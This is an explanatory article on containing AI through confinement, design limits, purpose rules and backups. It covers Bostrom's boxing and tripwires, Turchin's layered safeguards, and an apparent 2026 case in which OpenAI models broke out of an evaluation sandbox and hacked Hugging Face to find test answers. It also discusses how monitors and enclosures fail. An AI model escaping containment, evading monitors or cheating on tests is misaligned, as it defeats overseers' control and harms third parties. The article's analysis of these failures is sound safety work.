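# Containing dangerous AI through restricted use, purpose-built design and backups

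## What containment means and the three ways to attempt it

In AI safety, containment means limiting the harm an AI system can do, whatever its goals. Examples include cutting the system off from the internet, refusing to sell it to strangers, building it without any knowledge of explosives, and backing up the files it works on. The main appeal of these measures is that they don't require anyone to know what goes on inside the system. A modern AI system consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, which a training process has adjusted until the system performs well. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people are not much better at understanding these inner workings than at reading thoughts by looking into a brain.

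Many of the worries concern agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps. For example, an agent asked to book a trip to Lisbon searches for flights, compares them, fills in the forms and pays. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as when a swindler has a chatbot write letters in the style of a pensioner's bank. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be an agent that had copied itself onto rented computers beyond its developer's reach and paid the rent with money it earned online.

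Misuse and loss of control call for different precautions. When someone misuses an AI system, the system may be doing exactly what its user asks. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, so a password that keeps out swindlers does not restrain an AI agent.

### Containment, alignment and bans

A shopkeeper worried about theft can look for an honest cashier or keep no more than fifty pounds in the till. Looking for an honest cashier is like alignment, which means giving an AI the right aims. Limiting the cash is like containment. It caps the loss even if the shopkeeper has misjudged the cashier, but it does not make the cashier more honest, and it makes it harder to give change for large notes.

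Aguirre splits alignment into working out what people want, getting a system to act on it reliably, and getting the system to care about it rather than just act as if it does. He thinks genuine care is a far deeper challenge than reliable behaviour. An employee can follow every order perfectly with no commitment to the firm, and an employer who sees only the work would have trouble telling.

An aligned AI might obey its user, or it might serve humanity at large even against the user's instructions, and Aguirre describes a spectrum between the two. A perfectly obedient system would also obey a swindler, so alignment in the sense of obedience doesn't prevent misuse, and some limit on access or ability is still needed. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* treats containment and alignment as companion tasks. It adds that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to contain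 and align a system that can keep improving itself "constantly, in perpetuity".

Containment applies to a system that somebody has built or is building, while a ban stops people from building it in the first place. Writers do not always make this distinction. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* quotes a definition of containment as the power to steer, restrict or shut down a technology, whether it is in use or still being developed. Under that definition, a ban is the strictest form of containment.

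The narrower sense of containment is more useful for AI because restricting a system and restraining development carry such different risks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that favours being able to slow AI development when safety requires it, acknowledges that restraint could cede ground to authoritarian regimes, provoke a backlash, or build up an "overhang" of progress that later arrives too fast for society to adapt. A firm that keeps its own system off the internet runs few of those risks, but is more likely to end up with a less useful product. The two policies can also be combined. Aguirre, for example, would forbid one class of very capable systems and let people build most other kinds.

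### What a system can do and what it wants

A widely used division of the methods comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI that far exceeds human ability. Bostrom describes two problems of delegation. The first is an old one with any employee: a project's sponsor has to get the developers to carry out the sponsor's wishes. The second is that the developers have to get the AI to carry out the developers' wishes. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises Bostrom's view that developers cannot rely on watching the AI's behaviour to solve the second problem, so they need a more reliable way to control it.

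Bostrom offers two ways to control an AI, which John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014). Capability control limits what the AI can do, so that it poses no threat to people whatever its motivations. Motivation selection tries to give it benevolent, or at least harmless, motivations.

Capability control includes boxing, which limits the system's contact with the outside world, and stunting, which limits its abilities or the information it receives. Bostrom also lists incentives, which are arrangements in which cooperating serves the AI's own goals, and tripwires, which are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the system crosses a set limit.

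The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method* lists four methods. Roughly, direct specification means writing down the rules or values, domesticity means giving the system modest aims, indirect normativity means describing a procedure for finding the right values without stating them, and augmentation means enhancing a mind whose motives are already acceptable. An emulation of a human brain would be a candidate for augmentation.

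Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement, for two main reasons. First, it may not last. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that people cannot expect to keep a super-intelligent genie in its bottle forever, "or even for a short time", because it might trick the humans who guard it. Second, a system has to affect the world to be useful, and it could also do harm through any channel it uses for useful work. Stunting has the same trade-off, because a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to help, and a strong one may infer a great deal from very little information.

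*Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, reports the resulting conclusion that capability control is a short-term measure and that at some point people will want to choose what AIs are motivated to do. According to *Superintelligence 14*, Bostrom asks which set of methods suits the situation, rather than telling developers to pick only one.

This argument is stronger for some systems than for others. The point about durability assumes an AI that can outwit its keepers, so it is much weaker for one that they can still understand and catch misbehaving. It also has little bearing on misuse, where the adversary is a person. The point about usefulness applies at every level of ability, but containment limits usefulness less for some jobs than for others. A program that reads X-rays, for example, is just as useful without an email account. Even for superintelligence, *Superintelligence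 13* allows that the verdict may be too pessimistic. One conjecture is that a contained system might turn out almost as useful as an uncontained one that shares its makers' goals. Another is that it might at least help people reach a more stable position.

### Permission, ability and recovery

Proposals for containment can be sorted by whether they concern what people allow the AI to do, what it is able to do, or what people can recover afterwards.

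Restricted use sets rules for what the agent may do and who may use it. At the company, the agent may sort invoices but not pay them, and only two bookkeepers may log in. Purpose-built design limits what the agent is able to do. The agent holds no credentials for the bank account, so it cannot pay anyone, no matter who tells it to. Backups and fallbacks help the company recover if something goes wrong. Each night the company stores a copy of the ledger somewhere the agent cannot write to, and the bookkeepers still know how to close the month by hand.

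The three can fail independently, so it makes sense to use more than one. A bookkeeper may lend out the password. The agent may turn out to need the bank credentials because the company has grown and nobody has time to approve every payment. The stored ledger doesn't help if the agent has sent the client list to a competitor, or if the fault that corrupted the books also corrupted the copy.

Isolation counts as a limit on ability, even though it leaves the model itself unchanged, because what a system can do depends on its surroundings as well as its skills. A skilled hacker, for example, cannot break into anything from a room with no computer.

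This division differs from Bostrom's in places. Design can limit a system's aims as well as its abilities, and Bostrom classes giving a system only a modest goal as domesticity, which controls motivation rather than capability. His list of capability controls leaves out recovery, probably because of the kind of AI he had in mind. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that for Bostrom, either class of method has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive strategic advantage over people. Backups are for failures that leave people able to use them, which includes a great many failures and probably all the ones that a company keeping accounts will ever see.

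### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre defines dangerous abilities in terms of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). Designers can limit each one separately. Aguirre suggests reading AGI, which usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", as "autonomous general intelligence", meaning a system that has all three properties at a high level.

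More than a hundred researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. They adopted the scheme in their consensus. Most of the examples below are theirs, but the example of the small language model is Aguirre's.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding model (AlphaFold) | low | low | high |
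| Robotic lawn mower | high | low | low |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| Future self-driving car, better than any human driver | high | low | high |
| System with all three properties | high | high | high |

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it does nothing else and runs only when a scientist gives it a protein. A robot mower works all afternoon by itself, but it can only cut grass. People control both without difficulty.

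The car acts alone, at speed, and better than the people it replaces, but the Singapore group rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because its generality is low. To escape human direction and stay free of it, a system would have to do several very different things, such as obtaining computing power, concealing its activity, persuading people and dealing with whatever they tried next. The car can't do these things because it can only drive. A system with all three properties could attempt each task as it arose, do it competently, and continue without waiting for anyone's approval. Such systems are the hardest to align or control.

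The same reasoning applies when a designer takes away a different property. Without autonomy, a broad and intelligent system gives advice that a person has to act on before anything happens, though the advice may still be bad or manipulative. If a system can act on its own in many areas but isn't very intelligent, people have a good chance of noticing what it is doing and stopping it. The Singapore group links a line of research to each property: restricting how far an agent can influence the world, suppressing a model's capabilities in high-risk fields, and using systems no more intelligent than the task requires.

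A system with a negligible risk of loss of control can still be dangerous. The car can run somebody over, and a narrow biological model with no autonomy might help a trained person design a toxin. The scheme ranks systems by how hard they are to control, so it is a poor guide to accidents and misuse. Aguirre expresses a similar reservation in the chapter *Engineering the future*, which says that systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and will need major efforts to manage. Aguirre also compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, and being more of a tool does not make a system inherently safe.

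A more awkward problem is that these properties can change after the designer has set them. Aguirre notes that extra software wrapped around a language model can turn it into an agent, so a developer may release a model that only answers questions and a customer may soon have it acting on its own. Frontier systems have also increased in autonomy, generality and intelligence, according to the July 2026 consensus from Singapore. In March 2025, Aguirre described the combination of high levels of all three as unique to humans.

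The central objection to containment is that it works only where somebody chooses to apply it, and developers, users and states often stand to gain from systems that act more freely or handle more varied or harder tasks. A carefully contained AI may therefore make little difference. *Superintelligence 13* points out that an unconstrained AI can overtake it as soon as someone else is less careful.

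## Keeping a system inside a closed environment

Confinement, which Bostrom calls boxing, means running an AI in a closed environment with few or no channels to the outside. Operators can close an environment to different degrees, and the cheapest option is a software sandbox. This is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a whole machine, in which the AI can write files and run code. Only software separates the sandbox from anything else running on the same hardware.

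Machines on an isolated network exchange data with one another but have no open route to the internet. Some of these networks keep one or two approved connections, for example to a server that supplies software updates. An air gap is a physical break with no cable or wireless link, so data crosses only when somebody carries it over on a disk.

Operators can also limit a system's output, whichever kind of wall they choose. A system allowed one yes-or-no answer a day sends out 365 bits in a year, about enough to write down a postal address. Limits on volume work well for preventing the model itself from being copied out. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is roughly 175 gigabytes. Copying that over a link of one megabit per second would take sixteen days, which gives a guard plenty of time to notice. Turchin suggests making an AI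 program deliberately large for this reason, but concedes that the AI might manage to compress itself. Such limits do much less to stop short messages, such as a stolen password, which may be only ten characters long.

### The price of each channel

Suppose a firm asks a confined AI to write software for its warehouse. With no connections, the AI can't install standard software components, so the engineers link it to a store of approved ones. It also can't see why its program keeps crashing in the warehouse, so they let it read the error logs, which sit on a server that other programs share. Both decisions are sensible, but both give the AI a way to affect a machine outside its own. The engineers could refuse every such request, but a computer that sends nothing out is useless to the firm.

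An air gap doesn't remove this trade-off, because people still have to bring in the work and use the results. When an engineer copies the AI's code onto the warehouse server, that code leaves the closed environment. The AI can also affect the outside world through people, since its answers can mislead whoever reads them. Turchin quotes a list of seven AI containment problems by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and co-authors, which includes human factors and the tension between security and usability.

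The trade-off is mildest where people can check the output without trusting its source. For example, a simple program can check a mathematical proof line by line. A design for a new drug is harder to check, because the final test is giving the drug to people.

### Layers modelled on a nuclear power plant

Turchin treats confinement as one of several layers and borrows the arrangement from nuclear engineering. The article collects more than fifty ideas for containing an AI and sorts them into four levels.

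| Level | Nuclear power plant | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by design | Low-enriched fuel, and a reaction that limits itself | A design that fails safely, for example by halting |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Detectors that trigger control rods when the reaction speeds up | Limits on ability and self-improvement, and circuit breakers that trip at signs of revolt |
| Barriers | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from the outside world |
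| Remote measures | An exclusion zone, and iodine tablets for the neighbours | Means of stopping an AI that has got out |

Several mediocre barriers can together make a good one. If each of the four layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in ten thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001).

This depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single event disables every layer at once. The total probability of failure is then slightly over 1%, about a hundred times worse than before, and a fifth layer would hardly change it. Such events are more likely with AI than with uranium, because an AI can look for weak points in its containment. Turchin acknowledges that an agent capable enough to get through one layer may be capable enough to get through them all.

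The second level matters most in this scheme. Bostrom used "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has been cooperating starts to work against its operators. Turchin argues that this turn may be briefly visible, because an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so a monitor might still be able to read the decision. The interval could last as little as a millisecond, and Turchin noted in 2021 that most neural networks were too opaque to read this way. Many current models work through a problem in written text before they act, and monitors can read that text, although it may leave things out.

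Turchin also proposes using the most capable systems rarely. If each question put to an AI carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of getting through a thousand questions without a disaster is about 90% (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). After ten thousand questions it is 37%, and after a hundred thousand it is almost zero. A thousand questions might be enough for a research institute with a short list of hard problems, but a commercial chatbot answers that many almost immediately.

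Turchin thinks these layers have a fairly high probability of holding an AI of roughly human ability but may well fail against a superintelligence. A human-level AI in a box has limited computing power, and its most effective ways of improving itself, such as building and testing a copy, would show up in its use of the machine. A superintelligence could presumably get around each layer, including in ways the designers had not thought of. Turchin therefore wants confinement to stop a system from becoming superintelligent. Nobody knows at what level of ability the layers would stop working, and Turchin gives no method for measuring it.

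### The argument from computability

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors used a theorem about computer programs to argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for some programs and very hard for others. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, nobody could have said for certain whether a program that searched for a counterexample would ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can give the correct answer for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that takes the text of any program, finds out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own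 text, this new program would run forever if it stops and stop if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

Alfonseca and co-authors carry this over to harm. Imagine a perfect guard, a procedure that examines any program with its input and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether running it would harm people. Take any program T that only manipulates symbols and so is harmless by itself. Write a new program with two steps:

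1. Run T on its input until it stops.
2. Do something that certainly harms people.

The new program does harm if and only if T stops, because it reaches the harmful second step only after T finishes. A perfect guard could determine whether the new program is harmful without anyone running it, which would also settle whether T stops. The guard would therefore solve the halting problem for every T, which Turing proved impossible, so a perfect guard cannot exist.

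The proof is valid, but containment doesn't require a perfect guard. The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but a guard can label each program "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know", and the operator can run only those labelled "harmless". This makes the system less useful, because the guard will reject some harmless programs, but it need never let a harmful one through. The Linux operating system does something similar with small programs that users want to run inside its core. A checker rejects any program that it can't show to be safe, including some that are safe.

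The theorem is much less specific to superintelligence than the paper's title suggests. By the same reasoning, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file, yet people still protect their files by denying programs access to them. Alfonseca and co-authors apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Confinement is meant to make that assumption false.

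The reply defends containment in principle, but it isn't much help to anyone who wants to run a large AI model today. No one can verify that a network of a trillion numbers is harmless, or even write down a definition of harm that a checker could use, so an operator who ran only verified programs could not run such a model. Turchin adds that somebody would have to check even a proof of safety, so confidence never quite reaches certainty. It is more practical to verify the enclosure, which people designed and which is far simpler than the model inside it, though safety then depends on the enclosure being as good as its builders think it is.

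### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring the model to exploit a flaw in a program. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards that block such work in its public products. OpenAI (2026) described the setting as "a highly isolated environment". Its only network access was to an internal service for installing software.

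The models escaped this environment through previously unknown flaws, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), regards this as cheating rather than rebellion. The distinction matters less for confinement than it might seem, because the environment has to contain the models in either case.

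The known harm was modest. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, copied some private test data into a public dataset, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though not its customers' data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage.

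OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access. In early July, the company dealt with a related security problem, but those leading the response did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI's own first alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

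The agents' reasoning was in plain text, much as Turchin had hoped, and OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that models under evaluation run on a separate system, which the company does not monitor by default. OpenAI later estimated that its monitoring system, as it stood in August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though by August the company had the benefit of hindsight.

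The incident shows how layers of protection can fail together. OpenAI had removed the restraints on dangerous requests to measure dangerous abilities, and it had not used its monitors on the same runs. Containment therefore depended almost entirely on the sandbox. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The Chernobyl reactor also exploded during a test, and Turchin notes that it had no containment building and that its emergency generators were off.

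Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has audited the kind of systems used inside nuclear plants, where they are often air-gapped. Khlaaf sees a wide difference between the plants' idea of safety and that of large technology companies. Khlaaf told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that an environment with a connection for downloading software was never truly sealed. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, also thinks OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the test, though Saxe did not know the details of the setup. This seems a fairly easy precaution for an evaluation with a fixed list of tasks. Staff could have copied the necessary software in beforehand, with some delay whenever they had forgotten something.

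SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, all connected to tests by the security firm Irregular. The anonymous OpenAI employee said that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that engineers could not patch everything a creative AI might try.

### The pauses and the new rules

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually resumed this work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks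 ended.

This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Besides the incident, OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which committed the company to pausing at that level.

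OpenAI's new rules resemble Turchin's layers. Any job that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox. The company redesigned its networks so that breaking into one job or service should not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

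These measures are expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so five machines running models need about one more to supervise them. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the safer environments. No law governed the security of such internal work, so OpenAI could have chosen to spend less.

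A second failure followed in September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, in a statement covered by KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A configuration error is a more ordinary fault than an unknown flaw in somebody else's software, but in one way it is more worrying, because engineers can design an excellent enclosure and still set it up incorrectly.

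OpenAI then moved closer to what Khlaaf and Saxe had recommended. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also had its strongest models attack the new enclosures. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is much better to discover these weaknesses in a planned test than to learn of them from another organization's security team. But even deliberately strengthened enclosures still had weaknesses, and if the next round of attacks found none, that would show only that those particular attackers had failed to find any.

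In September OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. An AI laboratory has to keep containing new and more capable systems, whereas a reactor's control system may run the same software for years.

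Even a perfect enclosure would protect people only while the model stayed in it, and some uses require letting it out. An agent that books flights for customers, for example, needs internet access. The scheme in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* relies on confinement during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once OpenAI's staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

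## Limits on what an AI may be used for

After an AI system has left its closed environment, people can still set a purpose limit, which is a rule about what they may use the system for, whatever else it can do.

Limits on use take four main forms, all of which could apply to face-recognition software. A law can ban a use, for example by forbidding the police to scan everyone in a shopping street. It can allow the use but attach stricter duties, such as testing the software on people of every skin colour and keeping a record of each search. The company that sells the software can forbid some lawful uses in its contracts or usage policy. Finally, a rule can reserve a decision for people, so that the software may suggest a match but only an officer may decide to arrest somebody.

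Many of these rules depend on a system's intended purpose. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The same face-matching program could therefore be subject to few rules when it unlocks its owner's phone but strict ones when the police use it to search a crowd.

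The argument for purpose limits has three premises:

1. The gravest harms require access to certain levers, such as weapons, power grids and laboratories that can make toxins.
2. People can describe the uses that involve those levers in advance.
3. Somebody can enforce limits on those uses.

If all three are true, people can keep AI away from the levers and use it freely for almost everything else.

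### Levers and dual use

Restricting what an AI is used for can limit the harm it does, because it can't shell a town without access to a gun. However, an AI may gain access to systems that nobody gave it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody had assigned them to do so. A purpose limit governs how people use a system, so restraining the system itself also requires confinement or some other technical barrier.

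An AI can also do dangerous work without controlling any real-world system, leaving a person to do the rest. This is a particular problem with dual-use technology, which can serve both harmless and harmful ends. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and co-authors used a model for finding medicines to search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

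The researchers did not make any of these molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. Anyone who wanted to use them would still need the ingredients, equipment and skill to make them. Controls on laboratories could therefore still help prevent harm, but keeping AI out of the laboratory would not have prevented the design work.

Later research found a similar problem with proteins. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some of this software missed. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This study also took place entirely on computers. It suggests that screening DNA orders can be quite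 effective, since it applies to every order regardless of which AI produced the design, but that somebody has to keep updating the software.

### Describing a use in advance

Dual use is a bigger problem for the second premise. A limit such as "only for finding medicines" describes an intention, and a chemist looking for a medicine may run much the same software as one looking for a poison. Limits are easier to apply when they describe something an inspector can observe. For example, an inspector can give an app a photograph of a person to test whether it undresses them.

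Military uses are hard to define. US policy counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone that chose its own targets and had a working off switch would meet the American definition but lack one of China's five characteristics. If a ban on "autonomous weapons" used China's definition, both countries could support it and go on building that drone. The American terms have problems too, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends updating them.

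General-purpose models are also difficult to restrict by purpose, because their developers intend them for almost anything. The rules have to apply to each customer's use, which can change without anybody deciding to change it. Suppose a hospital buys an AI to summarise letters from family doctors. A receptionist notices that the summaries mention urgent symptoms first and starts booking those patients sooner. Each step is convenient, and a year later the hospital relies on the summaries to decide who can wait, although nobody has tested the AI for ranking patients.

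Under the AI Act, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. This rule works only if the customer notices the change, and the receptionist probably did not think of the new booking routine as a change of purpose. A list of permitted tasks deals with gradual spread better than a list of forbidden ones, because any new task needs approval. But it is also more annoying to work with, so staff have a reason to ignore it.

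### Bans and duties in the AI Act

The AI Act mostly lists the uses it bans or regulates and leaves other uses alone. It bans, for example, scoring citizens on their social behaviour and, with some exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work. For high-risk uses, providers must assess risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also follow rules on backup and on stopping the system, among other duties.

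A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, added to the list of bans and delayed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the new dates.

| Type of use | Example | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned in the original Act | Social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Banned by the amendment | "Nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | None | 2 December 2026 |
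| High-risk use on the Act's own list | Ranking job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk use inside a regulated product | Safety component of a lift | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and its new ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, applied only about four months later. The amendment postponed the duties for systems that rank job applicants by 16 months. One reason for the difference is that a duty to test a system requires some agreement about what counts as a good test, while a ban only has to describe what it forbids. When the European Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it noted that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Until the duties apply, employers who rank applicants with AI must still obey data-protection and discrimination law, but not the Act's specific rules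 for high-risk systems.

A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine is a serious threat to a large company with offices in Europe, but much less of one to an anonymous developer abroad who builds a nudification app on a model anyone can download. Regulators may still be able to act against app stores that distribute the app. The nudification ban is only days old, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

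The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), so it leaves out some of the uses closest to the most serious harms.

### Keeping military decisions in human hands

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012. According to the department's summary, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The department can also rewrite the directive, because it is department policy. In June 2026, President Trump's *National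 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days.

The United States and China have made a few joint statements about human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The commitment covers only one rare and recognisable decision. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The eight agreements listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) do not mention human control of weapons.

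After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". But Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

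The missing text matters because Bessent's description is ambiguous. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". If a drone selects and destroys one lorry in a convoy, that is surely a military decision, but it may not be a major military action. A written agreement could have settled which phrase applies.

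Even a precise agreement would be difficult to check. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer approved a strike, and a drone that waits for approval may look the same as one that doesn't. Human involvement can also become a formality. The US military says that people made the final decisions when it used AI tools in its conflict with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. How much human review achieves depends partly on the number of decisions. An officer who had to review 1,000 suggested targets in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each.

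### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The Department of Defense began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to a court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In late February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused.

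On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude posed a supply-chain risk to national security. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes. According to *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic held that Claude was not ready to be used safely for them. Much of the disagreement was therefore about who should decide how Claude could be used.

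The department's supporters argue that this is the government's job. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do. Governments also answer to voters, unlike AI companies. On the other side, a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. And "any lawful use" rules out only what the law bans, and United States law doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

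Anthropic challenged the department in two courts, with different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department's measures were unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still left the department free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

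On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk covered by that law. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for suppliers who might sabotage a product or extract data, rather than a contractor openly enforcing its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

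The final ruling may make little difference to how the department uses AI. Constantin reports that its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic's models. Anthropic's limits kept Claude out of uses the company objected to, but they couldn't stop the department from switching suppliers.

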